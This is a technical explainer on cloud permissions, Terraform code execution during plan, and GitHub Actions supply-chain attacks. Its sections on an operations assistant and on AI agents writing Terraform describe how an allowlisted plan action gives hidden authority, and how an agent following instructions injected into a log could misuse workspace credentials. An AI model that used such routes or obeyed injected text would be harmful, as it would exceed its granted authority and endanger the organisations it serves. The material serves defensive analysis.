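Google's standard Service Account User role includes `actAs` but doesn't let its holder create short-lived credentials for the account directly. That requires another role, Service Account Token Creator. However, a Service Account User who can also deploy code can write a program that uses the account's credentials, and so has, in Miller and Shapiro's terms, the authority without the permission.

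### Services that did not check

For some time, several Google services let users attach service accounts without checking that they had the `actAs` permission. Google Cloud acknowledges that this might have allowed users to gain "elevated, non-obvious permissions".

Google App Engine runs customers' web applications. Anyone with permission to deploy an application could supply code that ran under App Engine's default service account, even without permission to use that account. The account automatically received the Editor role, which can create and delete resources in most Google Cloud services. An administrator who allowed a contractor to deploy a small website could therefore have given the contractor's code the power to delete unrelated databases.

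The gap was wider in Google's managed version of Airflow, a program for scheduling data-processing jobs. Users could attach any service account in the project (Google's container for related resources), including accounts that administrators had set up for other purposes. Three data-processing services, Dataflow, Cloud Data Fusion and managed Spark, let users attach the default account of Compute Engine, Google's virtual-machine service. In Dataform, which runs data workflows, users could attach an account and start a workflow that ran under it.

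Google now requires all these services to make the check, but it has kept the old behaviour for some existing organisations. These include organisations with users who can deploy App Engine applications but lack permission to impersonate the default account, so the missing check gives those users extra authority. Enforcing the check without warning would presumably have stopped their deployments. Google sent the affected organisations instructions for turning off the old behaviour.

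Following those instructions doesn't necessarily reduce anyone's authority. For App Engine, the administrator makes sure that everyone who deploys applications has `actAs` on the default account, then turns on the check. Those people can still run the same code under that account, although a reviewer can now see their access in the policy. Their authority shrinks only if the administrator also reduces the account's permissions, which Google recommends but marks as optional.

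### Changes to default accounts

A default account lets a new service work immediately, without anyone deciding what permissions its programs need. But the account's permissions have to suit every program that might use it, so for years Google gave default accounts the Editor role.

De Burgh and Kapoor (2024), in *Introducing stronger default Org Policies for our customers*, announced that Google would stop giving default accounts this role in new organisations. They recommended a dedicated account for each application, with only the roles it needs. Google Cloud enforces the new policy for all organisations created on or after 3 May 2024, and for some created in the months before. Customers can turn it off.

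The change did not affect existing organisations, and adopting the policy later does not remove the role from accounts that already have it. Google Cloud advises administrators to replace Editor with narrower roles, and to simulate the effect first. Simulating first makes sense because after several years it may be hard to know which programs rely on which of the account's permissions. Two companies with identical lists of who may deploy can therefore face very different risks, depending on when they signed up.

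Google has also narrowed the default permissions of the Google APIs Service Agent, an account that customers don't manage. It runs internal processes on a customer's behalf, mostly for virtual machines. It automatically receives the Editor role in projects created before April 2026. In newer projects it normally gets a role for managing groups of virtual machines, but it still gets Editor if the customer enables Cloud Deployment Manager, Google's tool for creating resources from configuration files.

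AWS avoids some of these problems with service-linked roles, each of which belongs to one service that usually creates and manages it. If a customer sets up automatic scaling for virtual machines without naming a role, AWS uses the scaling service's own role and doesn't require PassRole. Skipping the check matters less here because the role needs permissions only for that service's work, not for whatever code a customer might run.

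Cloud Build, Google's service for building software, used to run builds under its own account by default. That account could have unnecessarily broad permissions, such as access to every storage bucket in the project. In May and June 2024, Google Cloud switched new projects to Compute Engine's default account, and the person submitting a build now needs the `actAs` permission on that account. Existing projects kept the old account, and organisations could opt out of the change.

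The switch adds a check on the requester, but a build's access still depends on the default account's roles. In an organisation that predates May 2024 and never adopted the stricter policy, Compute Engine's default account in a new project may still receive the Editor role automatically. A build there could then run with more access than the old account had. Google describes a third option, an account the customer specifies for builds, as generally the most secure.

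## Infrastructure as code: when planning a change runs code

Suppose the company wants the operations assistant to help draft changes to its servers and networks, but not to make them. It adds `plan(configuration)` to the allowlist so that the assistant can run Terraform's preview command on any configuration it writes. It leaves out `apply`, which carries out the changes. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, planning doesn't carry out the changes it proposes. However, it can run programs specified in the configuration, often on a machine that holds credentials for the company's cloud account. This makes the new entry riskier than `read_logs`, though the two look about equally harmless.

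### What Terraform loads and runs at each stage

Terraform manages outside services through providers, plugins that each handle one service, such as AWS. HashiCorp's *How Terraform works with plugins* describes these plugins as executable programs that Terraform's core invokes. A configuration uses a provider to manage resources, such as servers, and to query data sources, such as the details of an existing network. It can also include modules, reusable bundles of configuration that may refer to other modules and providers.

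The first stage, `terraform init`, prepares a working directory. According to HashiCorp's *terraform init command*, the command reads the configuration to find where Terraform keeps its state, the record of everything it manages. It then downloads the modules and providers that the configuration refers to, directly or indirectly. It may need credentials for the state storage and for any private module sources.

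According to trackr.live's *Plan Before Review* (2026), a post on a security blog, `terraform init` verifies and installs provider packages, which contain other people's code, but doesn't normally launch them. `terraform validate` only checks a configuration for errors, but it does launch them, because it needs each provider's description of the settings that provider accepts.

Init also records the provider versions it selected, with their checksums, in a lock file so that later runs use the same ones. HashiCorp's *Dependency Lock File* notes that this file doesn't cover remote modules. Terraform selects the newest module version that the configuration allows, so a pipeline that starts from a clean machine may load a version released after the last review. Specifying an exact version prevents this for modules in HashiCorp's public registry, which, according to trackr.live, has tied each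 published version to a fixed commit since January 2024. Modules from other sources need to be pinned separately.

During the second stage, `terraform plan`, Terraform starts the providers, reads the current condition of existing objects, compares it with the configuration and proposes changes. The providers need credentials for the services they read. According to HashiCorp's *Query infrastructure data*, Terraform also queries data sources during this stage, but it postpones a query until apply if the query depends on a value that isn't available yet, such as the address of a server that the plan would create.

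Whether a data source is read-only depends on how the provider's author wrote it, although HashiCorp describes data sources as read-only. HashiCorp publishes the External provider, whose data source runs a program on the machine running Terraform and reads the program's output. Teams use it to get information from services that have no provider. *Terraform CI code execution restrictions* (Frank, 2022) points out that the program runs during plan. A custom provider can also run a program during plan, and anyone can publish one to the public registry.

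In the third stage, `terraform apply`, Terraform makes the changes, so it needs credentials that can create and delete resources. It may also run provisioners, extra steps attached to a resource. HashiCorp's *Use provisioners to perform post-apply operations* lists three built-in types: one copies files to a new resource, another runs a program there, and the third runs a program on Terraform's own machine. They run when Terraform creates a resource or, if the author chooses, when it destroys one. Because apply usually follows a review, a hostile provisioner has to get past a reviewer before it runs, whereas a program called by the External data source may run before anyone reviews it.

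The setup determines what a program can reach during plan. The state's storage and the cloud account may have separate credentials, as trackr.live notes, and the program may not have access to both. But access to the state alone can expose secrets. Bevc's *Keeping your infrastructure as code secure* shows that a database password appears there in plain text even if the configuration's author marks it as sensitive or keeps it in a separate secrets manager. Terraform needs the value to detect when it changes. Recent versions let authors keep selected values out of the state if the provider supports it.

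### HashiCorp's position on untrusted configuration

HashiCorp doesn't regard code execution during plan as a flaw. It explained its position in 2023, when it fixed a different problem, CVE-2023-4782, in version 1.5.7. That flaw let a malicious configuration make `terraform init` write files of the attacker's choosing on the machine. HashiCorp said that Terraform treats configuration as trusted during plan and apply and "does not attempt to defend against malicious modules and providers" at those stages. Init is meant to be safer, so that users can inspect what it has installed before they run anything.

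The flaw therefore mattered only to people who ran init on untrusted configuration and relied on checking the downloads before going further. HashiCorp's hosted service, then called Terraform Cloud, runs init and plan together, so its users never had a chance to check the downloads in between. For that reason, HashiCorp concluded that the flaw didn't break the service's documented security model.

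OpenTofu, an open-source fork of Terraform, takes the same approach. Its threat model treats dependencies as arbitrary third-party code that operators must review after installation, according to OSV's *GHSA-w2jf-268q-mrvh* (2025). The advisory describes flaws that could make `tofu init` crash or exhaust the machine's memory, which OpenTofu fixed in version 1.10.7. The flaws were minor, but they could take effect before operators could review the dependencies.

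HashiCorp's hosted service, now called HCP Terraform, lets customers give a team permission to plan changes to a workspace (the service's unit for one set of infrastructure) but not to apply them. HashiCorp's *Security model* states that, from a security perspective, "the plan permission is equivalent to the write permission". Both stages can execute arbitrary code with access to all of the workspace's variables and state. HashiCorp offers the plan permission as protection against accidents, not against malicious users.

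If the assistant's allowlist includes `plan(configuration)` and the configuration may use any provider, the action accepts any program. By the earlier argument, the assistant's authority then includes everything the planning machine's credentials allow. Leaving `apply` off the allowlist helps only if those credentials can do less than the ones `apply` would use.

### Planning changes before anyone has reviewed them

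Many teams keep their configuration in a shared repository, where engineers propose changes through pull requests that others review before merging. A pipeline often plans each pull request automatically and posts the result, so reviewers can see, for example, that a two-line edit would replace the main database. But this means the proposed configuration has already run by the time anyone reads it, and a rule that two people must approve every merge takes effect too late to prevent that.

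By default, HCP Terraform starts a plan when someone commits to a connected repository or opens a pull request there. It doesn't check who wrote the change, so someone who can push a branch can run code with the workspace's secrets without an HCP Terraform account. HashiCorp places malicious contributions outside its threat model and advises customers to turn off plans for pull requests if untrusted users can open them. The service doesn't automatically plan pull requests from forks, the separate copies of a repository through which outsiders usually contribute.

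Atlantis, an open-source server that runs Terraform for pull requests, also runs plans automatically unless its administrator turns this off. Atlantis' *Security* warns that requiring approval for apply is "not enough" to protect against malicious pull requests. It suggests installing the permitted providers in advance and blocking outgoing connections, or running an internal provider registry. Administrators can also add a check before each plan, for example to reject certain data sources or require a colleague's approval. Atlantis ignores pull requests from forks by default, and its maintainers advise against using it on public repositories. DoorDash, the delivery company, runs Atlantis in isolated or specially configured installations, and argues that weak defaults in this kind of software can create a false sense of security.

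GitHub, which hosts many of these repositories, normally withholds secrets from workflows that public forks trigger. trackr.live reports that since July 2026, GitHub's standard step for fetching code has also refused by default to fetch a fork's proposed changes in workflows that run with the main repository's privileges. The change doesn't affect pull requests from branches within the same repository, so it doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen an employee's account.

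Another option is to give plan weaker credentials. HashiCorp's *Terraform security* notes that planning generally needs only read access, and that some organisations in regulated industries use separate credentials for planning and applying. Code that runs during plan then can't use the plan credentials to delete a database, but it may still be able to read the database's password from the state and log in.

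trackr.live therefore recommends keeping plans for forks away from production credentials and production state altogether. This has a cost, because a plan made without the real state can't show what would really change. The proposed compromise is to start with checks that need no credentials, such as formatting and static analysis, and to run the real plan only after someone has approved it or the change has reached a trusted branch.

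### A plan that ran as JavaScript

The text that a plan produces can also be dangerous if another program interprets it. Kartverket, Norway's mapping authority, publishes ready-made workflows for GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. One of them, `run-terraform`, planned a proposed change and posted the output as a comment on the pull request. According to *CVE-2022-39326 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a malicious pull request could make the workflow execute arbitrary JavaScript. The flaw affected all users of versions before 2.7.5.

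sisaku-security's *GHSA-f9qj-7gh3-mhj4* traces the cause to the step that posted the comment. The workflow inserted Terraform's output into a piece of JavaScript without neutralising the symbols that mark embedded code, so part of the "text" could run as a program. The author of a pull request was allowed to propose configuration, and the configuration influenced the output. The injected code ran in the workflow's own context, with whatever access the workflow had.

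Version 2.7.5 fixed the problem. For users who couldn't upgrade, NVD lists a workaround of reviewing outsiders' pull requests before letting them trigger a build. The workaround covers more than the fix. The fix stopped JavaScript from running in the comment step, but Terraform would still have run any program that the configuration started during plan.

### Mercari's restrictions

Mercari, a Japanese online marketplace, lets its development teams define their own infrastructure in a shared Terraform repository. After attackers compromised Codecov, a tool Mercari used in its pipelines, in 2021, the company began to tighten pipeline security. It had already moved the pipeline's settings to a separate repository with stricter access, so that people who could edit infrastructure definitions couldn't also edit the steps that processed them. Frank, a Mercari security engineer, described the work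 that followed.

The main restriction applies at init. Mercari downloads the providers its security team has reviewed, checks each file against an approved hash and builds the files into a directory in the image that the pipeline runs in. Init can install providers only from that directory, so Terraform won't fetch an unapproved provider even if a developer names one in the configuration.

Mercari's platform team keeps its list of approved providers, with their hashes, in a restricted repository. The hashes matter because an attacker who controls a provider's releases could replace an existing version without changing its number. Terraform's own lock file also contains hashes, but it is normally in the same repository as the configuration, where someone who opens a pull request can edit both.

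Frank recommends requiring review and approval before plan runs, and limiting the privileges of the plan stage. Between plan and apply, an automated check stops the run if any resource in the plan has a provisioner. Mercari couldn't exclude provisioners the way it excluded providers, because provisioners are part of the Terraform program and, in 2022, had no setting to disable them. Frank describes such checks as guard rails for developers and doesn't consider them a security mechanism.

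Even with these measures, an approved provider can do everything it was built to do. If the approved list includes the External provider, a configuration can still run programs during plan. Frank also thinks a capable attacker could hide malicious code among hundreds of legitimate lines in a provider, so the security team might miss it.

Banning provisioners doesn't keep programs out of the configuration either. OpenTofu's *Provisioners* advises users to avoid provisioners where they can and instead pass a new server its setup script through the cloud platform. Many standard Linux images run such a script when they first start. The script runs on the new server, under whatever role the configuration attached to that server, so the pipeline's credentials are safer. This doesn't count against Mercari's design, whose stated aim was to protect the pipeline, but a reviewer still has to read the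 script.

### What a plan leaves out

Reviewers often base their decision on the plan's output, which lists the objects that Terraform would add, change or destroy. This is a good way to catch honest mistakes, but the output doesn't record everything a configuration does, even during planning. If a data source runs a program, the output may show the value the program returned, but not which files it read or which machines it contacted.

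OpenTofu can't model the effects of provisioners in a plan "because they can in principle take any action". Rice's theorem poses the same difficulty for any checker. Frank found that the plan data includes a provisioner's command if it is fixed text, but if the command contains a variable, the data lists only the variable's name. A policy can therefore approve particular fixed commands, but it can't check the full text of a command that Terraform assembles later. The logs may not help afterwards, since OpenTofu suppresses the output of a provisioner whose settings include a sensitive value.

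The plan reviewers saw may also differ from the one Terraform applies. A plan for a pull request is usually speculative, meaning nobody intends to apply it directly. HashiCorp warns that other changes to the infrastructure in the meantime can alter the outcome, and tells users to check the final plan too. A new module release can have the same effect if the configuration accepts a range of versions.

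Saving a plan to a file and applying that file avoids most of this drift. The file also holds more than the displayed output, including the full configuration and every planned value. But it stores passwords and other sensitive values in cleartext, so a team can't safely share it in a pull request. For these reasons, trackr.live tells reviewers to read the changed configuration itself, along with any scripts it refers to and any edits to modules, provider sources or the lock file.

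### Agents that write Terraform

HashiCorp now promotes HCP Terraform as the place to control AI agents that write configuration and start runs by themselves (InfoQ, September 2026). An agent may plan a change, read the result and try again many times, with no person looking at each attempt.

In HashiCorp's design, the agent proposes changes under its own narrowly scoped identity, and automated policies check each run between plan and apply. If a run fails a mandatory policy, it stops, and the agent can't override that. This is a reasonable way to stop an agent from creating a public database by mistake. It doesn't protect against code that runs during plan, because the policies are checked only after plan has finished. For example, a policy that allows only modules from the company's registry, if checked at this point, would reject an outside module only after Terraform had downloaded and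 evaluated it.

HashiCorp also writes that the agent never holds cloud secrets, since each run gets temporary credentials that expire when the run ends. The agent itself doesn't hold them, but the configuration it writes runs where they are available. HashiCorp says that anyone who can upload configuration and start runs has indirect access to the workspace's state, and it describes its policy checks as "guardrails, not a security boundary". An agent that follows instructions hidden in a log could write configuration that uses this access. Short-lived credentials and a separate workspace for each agent would still limit the damage.

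### CloudFormation, Pulumi, Ansible and Helm

Other tools for the same work run user-supplied code in different places, and a preview isn't equally passive in all of them.

Pulumi is the closest to Terraform. Its users describe infrastructure in a general-purpose language such as Python or TypeScript, so the configuration is a program, and previewing a change runs it. Pulumi's engine also starts plugins, either as executables or through a language runtime. The program and plugins normally run on the machine where someone typed the command, with the credentials available there.

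With AWS CloudFormation, the user submits a template and AWS makes the changes from its own servers, not the user's machine. It uses the user's permissions or a role that the user passes to the service. The template can define functions that run later under their own roles. Previewing a change can also run code if the template calls a macro that is already installed in the account. A macro is a function that rewrites templates. The template's author chooses which macro to call and what input to give it, so the macro's own permissions limit what the author can do through it.

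Ansible mostly runs code on the machines it manages. It logs in to each one, typically over SSH, and runs tasks as the login user or, if the instructions specify it, as the administrator. Some expressions run on the controlling machine instead. Ansible can preview changes in check mode, but a task's author can mark the task to run for real even in that mode.

Helm packages applications for Kubernetes. It fills in templates on the user's machine and sends the resulting manifests to the cluster with the user's Kubernetes credentials. The template language can't start programs, so rendering an untrusted package is much safer than planning an untrusted Terraform configuration. Installing the package, however, carries the same risks as sending its manifests through `apply_manifest`.

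## Build and release pipelines: how they have been compromised

Companies use CI/CD pipelines for many jobs, including planning Terraform changes. Many pipelines also publish software, often from a machine that holds the publishing keys, so anyone who gets a program into the pipeline may be able to reach everyone who installs that software.

Attackers have targeted GitHub Actions since late 2024. Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, cites GitHub figures showing that the service grew from about 23 million jobs a day in early 2024 to 71 million once a new backend was running.

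### From an event to a running program

A GitHub Actions run starts with an event, such as someone pushing code to a repository, opening a pull request or writing a comment. GitHub then finds the repository's workflow files that respond to that event. Each workflow file is stored alongside the code and lists steps for a machine called a runner to carry out. A step can fetch the code, run a script or call a reusable component, as Datadog's *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) explains. GitHub calls these components "actions", but in an allowlist's terms they are arguments that name a program to fetch. GitHub's marketplace lists more than 30,000 of them.

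The runner also needs credentials. Some are secrets, which are passwords and keys that the project's owners have stored with GitHub for tasks such as publishing releases. GitHub also issues each job a token for working on the repository itself, such as adding a label or posting a comment.

GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* describes how the event that triggers a workflow affects the secrets and permissions the runner receives. When an outsider proposes a change from a fork, the ordinary event, `pull_request`, uses the workflow file from the proposal, so the outsider can rewrite every step. GitHub makes this safe by withholding the secrets and issuing a read-only token. Another event, `pull_request_target`, responds to the same proposals but uses the workflow file from the repository's default branch, which outsiders can't change. It supplies the secrets and a token that can also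 write, which is safe as long as the workflow never runs anything from the proposal.

The first event lets an outsider choose the program but provides almost no credentials, while the second provides credentials but doesn't let the outsider choose the program. Some workflows undo this separation by using the second event to fetch and run the outsider's code. The developer usually had a legitimate reason, such as tests that need a password for a private package server.

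Four ordinary permissions can put code into a pipeline:

- Someone who may propose a change supplies the code that the pipeline tests.
- Someone who may edit a workflow file supplies the steps.
- Whoever controls a third-party component supplies whatever its name currently refers to.
- Anyone who may write a comment or name a branch supplies code if a workflow pastes that text into a script.

Workflow files use other files, so protecting only the workflow files isn't enough. MITRE lists a separate technique in which the attacker leaves the workflow file unchanged and edits a build script or unit test that it uses.

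GitHub's early defaults made all this riskier because every workflow received a token that could read and write almost everything in the repository. According to Houwing, GitHub made the default token read-only in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories. The risk therefore depends partly on a project's age, as it does with Google's default accounts.

### A pull request that ran with Trivy's credentials

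Trivy scans software for known security flaws, and many companies run it in their pipelines. According to Snyk's *Trivy GitHub Actions Supply Chain Compromise*, Trivy's repository had contained a vulnerable `pull_request_target` workflow since October 2025. An automated checker flagged the flaw on 29 November, but it was still there three months later.

On 28 February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw exploited the workflow and stole a token. The attack required only permission to open a pull request, which anyone with a GitHub account can do on a public repository. The token belonged to an automated account at Aqua Security, the company that maintains Trivy, and Aqua used the token in at least 33 workflows across its organisation. The next day, the attacker used the token to make the Trivy repository temporarily private, delete releases and publish a malicious extension for a code editor.

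Aqua disclosed the incident and began replacing its credentials. It didn't replace them all at once, and the maintainers later said the attackers might have seen some of the new ones. Credentials that still worked afterwards made a larger attack possible on 19 March. A token limited to one repository would have given the attackers much less access.

Trivy was one target of a wider automated campaign, which Datadog describes as AI-powered. StepSecurity, a company that monitors pipelines, found that the attacker, hackerbot-claw, ran code in more than half of the repositories it targeted. Datadog was also a target, but its existing controls stopped the attack.

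Attackers had already exploited the same event in August 2025 to run code in the pipeline of Nx, a tool for building software. Datadog notes that GitHub had published advice on avoiding the problem more than four years earlier. Fiedler and Larson, who work on security for the Python Software Foundation, helped several projects recover. In *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (2026), they argue that the maintainers in the incidents they describe were not careless, because the unsafe version of such a workflow is "one line away from the safe one". That seems fair, given how many projects with competent maintainers made the same mistake.

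### Workflow files planted with stolen credentials

An attacker with a maintainer's credentials can compromise a pipeline even if its workflows have no flaws. By default, everyone with write access to a repository can trigger its workflows, as GitHub (2026) noted when it introduced a way to change this. Someone with write access can therefore edit a workflow file and have the runner carry out the new steps. Write access often includes the ability to use the project's secrets, though most teams think of it as permission to change the code.

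In May 2026, a campaign called Megalodon used this route on a large scale. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, reported in *Megalodon Supply Chain Attack Impacts More Than 5,500 GitHub Repositories* (2026) that the attackers had automatically inserted malicious code into workflows to steal passwords and keys.

A campaign called GhostAction, first seen in September 2025, returned in the autumn of 2026. *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that by 9 October the security company Socket had identified more than 500 accounts that had committed a malicious GitHub Actions workflow in the previous two days. One account belonged to pyxel's developer; pyxel is a popular game engine. The attacker used another account to push the workflow to 318 repositories in 16 minutes. The workflow was disguised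 as a security audit. It collected the project's secrets and searched the repository's entire history for keys, including any committed by accident and later deleted.

These totals count repositories where an attacker planted a workflow, which is easier to observe than whether it ran. McCarthy, Ramati and their colleagues at Wiz, a cloud security company, recovered more than 13,500 branches that another campaign had planted from more than 850 compromised accounts (*Gheist*, 2026). In public repositories, every run they checked was waiting for an approval that GitHub had recently begun to require, and the code had never executed. The workflows did run in private repositories and on companies' own GitHub servers, which lacked that protection. In enterprise organisations, the attackers also copied private code, and hours later someone used cloud credentials from the same organisation to list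 the contents of its Amazon secrets store.

A fourth campaign, wfx-loot, began on 10 November. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Aikido found 4,837 compromised accounts had opened test pull requests in 61,764 repositories. The malicious code ran and sent out credentials in more than 1,800 of those repositories, or about 3%. The true figure may be higher, since the attacker deleted the run and its logs within about a minute, and outside researchers can't see private repositories.

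| Campaign | Accounts | Where the attackers planted or tested | Confirmed result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostAction, 2025 | 327 | 817 repositories | 3,325 stolen secrets | The Hacker News |
| Megalodon, May 2026 | No count | More than 5,500 repositories | No separate count of runs | ThaiCERT |
| Gheist, from 15 September 2026 | More than 850 | More than 13,500 branches | Runs in private repositories, none in the public ones checked | McCarthy and Ramati |
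| GhostAction, from 7 October 2026 | More than 500 | Tens of thousands of repositories | No separate count of runs | The Hacker News |
| wfx-loot, from 10 November 2026 | 4,837 | 61,764 repositories | Runs in more than 1,800 repositories | Zorz |

Adding up the rows would count some victims more than once, because they appear in several campaigns. McCarthy and Ramati found 57 accounts from Gheist's first phase among Megalodon's victims, and in more than 100 repositories, the wfx-loot attacker inserted code into a workflow that GhostAction had left behind. McCarthy and Ramati traced some of the stolen credentials to malware on people's computers and others to earlier attacks on software suppliers, including the one on Trivy. A flawed workflow in one project can therefore give attackers the credentials to plant workflows in many others.

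People also tend to have write access to many projects besides their own. In the wfx-loot campaign, 10,431 of the test pull requests went to repositories that the compromised account didn't own but could write to as a collaborator or member.

Replacing the stolen credentials wasn't always enough to end the intrusion. The wfx-loot script also changed settings in victims' AWS and Azure accounts. One change let workflows in the compromised repository sign in to Azure even after the owner had replaced every token. Someone has to find and remove each of these changes in every affected cloud account.

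### Version tags that moved

A workflow usually refers to a third-party component by its repository and a version tag. Like a container image's tag, this tag can be moved to point to different code, which every workflow using the tag then fetches on its next run.

In March 2025, attackers compromised `tj-actions/changed-files`, a component that tells a workflow which files a change affects. They pointed its version tags at malicious code that printed secrets in the build logs, which outsiders can also read if the repository is public. Snyk puts the number of repositories the attack could have affected at about 23,000, which is not the number that lost secrets.

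According to Houwing, attackers first compromised another component, `reviewdog/action-setup`, and this most likely exposed the token of the automated account that maintained `tj-actions/changed-files`. A company could have examined `changed-files` thoroughly and still have had no reason to think about reviewdog.

A year later, on 19 March 2026, attackers redirected 75 of the 76 version tags of Trivy's component for GitHub workflows to malicious code. They skipped the remaining tag because it already pointed to the version on which they had based their own. They also replaced tags of a second component, which installs Trivy, and released a malicious version of Trivy itself. The altered workflow component stole credentials and then ran the normal scan, so affected pipelines appeared to be working properly.

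The maintainers finished restoring the component's tags about 12 hours after the attack began. More than 10,000 workflow files referred to the component, but only those that ran during that window and used a moved tag would have fetched the malicious code. The maintainers also removed the malicious releases, restricted the organisation's tokens and turned on a GitHub feature that prevents anyone from moving the tags of published releases. *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (Trent, 2026) reports that two operators of TeamPCP, the group behind the attack, were under arrest by the end of August.

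Fiedler and Larson report that the Trivy compromise exposed a token for PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, and that malicious releases of the LiteLLM and Telnyx packages followed. Both projects replaced their tokens, removed the releases and moved to Trusted Publishers, which lets a project publish without storing a long-lived token.

### Comments and branch names pasted into scripts

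A GitHub workflow often needs text that a user wrote, such as the title of a pull request. If the workflow's author inserts that text directly into a script, GitHub fills it in before the shell reads the script, so the shell can run the text as code. This is the same mistake as SQL injection, and Datadog recommends a similar remedy, which is to pass the text to the script as a separate value so that the shell treats it as data.

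In December 2024, an attacker opened a pull request to Ultralytics, a widely used computer vision library, from a branch whose name contained code. A workflow inserted the name into a shell command, which ran the code. The attacker used this access to alter the project's cache, where workflows keep files to avoid downloading or rebuilding them each time. The release workflow later took the altered files from the cache and published two versions that secretly mined cryptocurrency. The attacker then uploaded two more malicious versions with a PyPI token that the project hadn't revoked.

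The cache connects workflows that are supposed to have different levels of access. Earlier in 2024, the researcher Adnan Khan had shown that a workflow with no secrets and a read-only token could alter the cache and so influence a release. A reviewer who looked only at the first workflow's credentials would have concluded that it could do little harm.

In April 2026, an attacker compromised the Python package elementary-data by posting a comment. The project had a workflow that responded to comments and inserted their text into a shell script. According to Fiedler and Larson, code in a single crafted comment on a pull request ran with a token that could write to the repository. The attacker used the token to add a malicious file and mark the result as a new release, which the project's own pipeline then published to PyPI. Removing the stored PyPI token wouldn't by itself have prevented this,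 since the attacker didn't need to steal it.

Anyone listing that project's permissions would probably have ranked commenting as the least risky. Most public projects let strangers comment because they want bug reports, so forbidding comments would be too drastic a fix for a faulty script.

### How many organisations have such workflows

In research for its *2026 State of DevSecOps* report, Datadog found that 38% of organisations had at least one GitHub Actions workflow that was vulnerable to script injection or had a dangerous trigger, such as `pull_request_target`. The Ultralytics and elementary-data workflows were vulnerable to script injection. In its article, Datadog doesn't give the number of organisations or explain how it selected them, so the figure may not hold for companies in general. Datadog also sells a tool that detects these flaws.

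The 38% is the share of organisations with at least one vulnerable workflow, so it includes a company with a thousand sound workflows and one bad one. The share of workflows that are vulnerable would be lower. A vulnerable workflow may not have been exploited, and a stranger might not be able to exploit it, since an attacker would first need access if the repository is private.

The figure also excludes stolen credentials, which the campaigns of autumn 2026 relied on, and flaws in third-party components. When Datadog counted vulnerabilities in components as well as workflows, about two-thirds of organisations had at least one.

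### GitHub's changes for outsiders' proposals

In a plan published in March 2026, GitHub (2026) cited tj-actions, Nx and Trivy as evidence that attackers were targeting build automation as well as the software it produces. GitHub has since changed many defaults, but it acknowledges that no single measure can stop these attacks, because each exploits several weaknesses in turn.

Pull requests from outsiders have received the most attention. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) describes the first change in how they are handled. Since 8 December 2025, `pull_request_target` has always used the workflow file from the default branch. Before that, a pull request aimed at a forgotten branch could run the outdated workflow stored there, even if the maintainers had fixed the default branch's copy. The change does not fix flaws in the default branch's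 copy.

In June 2026, GitHub (2026) changed its standard component for fetching code so that, by default, it refuses to fetch changes proposed from a fork in privileged workflows. This probably would have stopped the February attack on Trivy, if the vulnerable workflow used that component. GitHub extended the change to older versions in July. Projects that had pinned the component to an exact version as a precaution have to upgrade it themselves, so they may be the last to get this protection.

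GitHub acknowledges that the refusal has gaps. A workflow can fetch the same code with another tool, or fetch untrusted code from an unrelated repository. The refusal doesn't apply to workflows that respond to comments. Owners can also turn it off, using a setting with "unsafe" in its name so that reviewers will notice it.

A broader measure is to block `pull_request_target` by default. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) set 2 December 2026 as the date for doing this in public repositories, a month later than first planned. GitHub scheduled two trials of two hours each in November, during which affected workflows would fail and their owners would learn that they depended on the event. Administrators can allow the event again for particular workflows.

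Blocking `pull_request_target` stops more attacks than the change to the fetching component. That change would not have stopped the Ultralytics attacker, who did not need a workflow to fetch code because the branch name was enough. Fiedler and Larson cite an analysis that traced the attack to a `pull_request_target` workflow, so the block would have prevented it. The block would not have stopped the attack on elementary-data, because a comment started that workflow. The block does not apply to private repositories or to repositories whose owners had already set their own policy on events.

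In June 2026, GitHub also made the shared cache read-only for workflows that untrusted people can trigger, unless the workflow's author opts out. This closes the path from the Ultralytics test workflow to its release workflow, about a year and a half after the attack.

### GitHub's changes for the other three routes

GitHub introduced rules in June 2026 to defend against planted workflow files by separating permission to write code from permission to run workflows. An administrator can let a contractor edit the code while only maintainers can start the pipeline. The rules help much less when an attacker has stolen a maintainer's token, as in the GhostAction campaign, because maintainers can still run workflows.

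The approval requirement that stopped Gheist's public runs is better suited to defending against stolen tokens. Since 28 July 2026, GitHub (2026) has automatically held workflow runs that it identifies as potentially malicious until someone with write access approves them. That person must approve them through a signed-in web session, so a thief who has only a token can't do it, though one who also controls the owner's browser session presumably can.

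This protection applies only to public repositories on GitHub's own site, but companies tend to keep their most valuable credentials in private ones. It also depends on recognising a malicious run. The wfx-loot code ran in more than 1,800 repositories in November, months after the protection began. Many of these were presumably public, since Aikido could observe them from outside. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) notes that owners still have to decide who reviews a held run and what evidence the reviewer should ask for. A busy maintainer who sees a held run called "security audit" might well approve it.

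GitHub (2025) let administrators block a particular third-party component or version, even if another policy allows it. This is useful once somebody has reported a problem. In the Trivy attack, most of the harm would have happened in the 12 hours before the maintainers finished restoring the tags. Pinning the component beforehand works even if nobody has reported a problem.

GitHub also changed Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates to the software a project depends on. Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. The delay would have kept it from proposing the malicious Trivy release, which the maintainers withdrew the same day. It wouldn't have helped with the moved tags, because the workflows already named those versions and needed no update to run them.

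GitHub also runs npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Many npm packages contain a script that runs on installation, so adding a package's name to a project's list of dependencies can be enough to run its author's code in the pipeline. In June 2026 GitHub announced that npm's next major version would disable these scripts by default and let users approve the ones they need. Even with the scripts disabled, the rest of the package's code still runs when the finished software or a test calls it.

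Workflows have no comparable default protection against text pasted into their scripts. GitHub can't simply stop workflows from using titles and comments, because many use them safely. The flaw lies in how each script handles the text, and GitHub offers a scanner that looks for it. Fiedler and Larson also suggest turning off the dangerous triggers, including the one for comments, across a whole organisation. Repositories may need converting first, and in November 2026 Larson was still converting the last few in Python's own GitHub organisation before the foundation could turn on the policy there.

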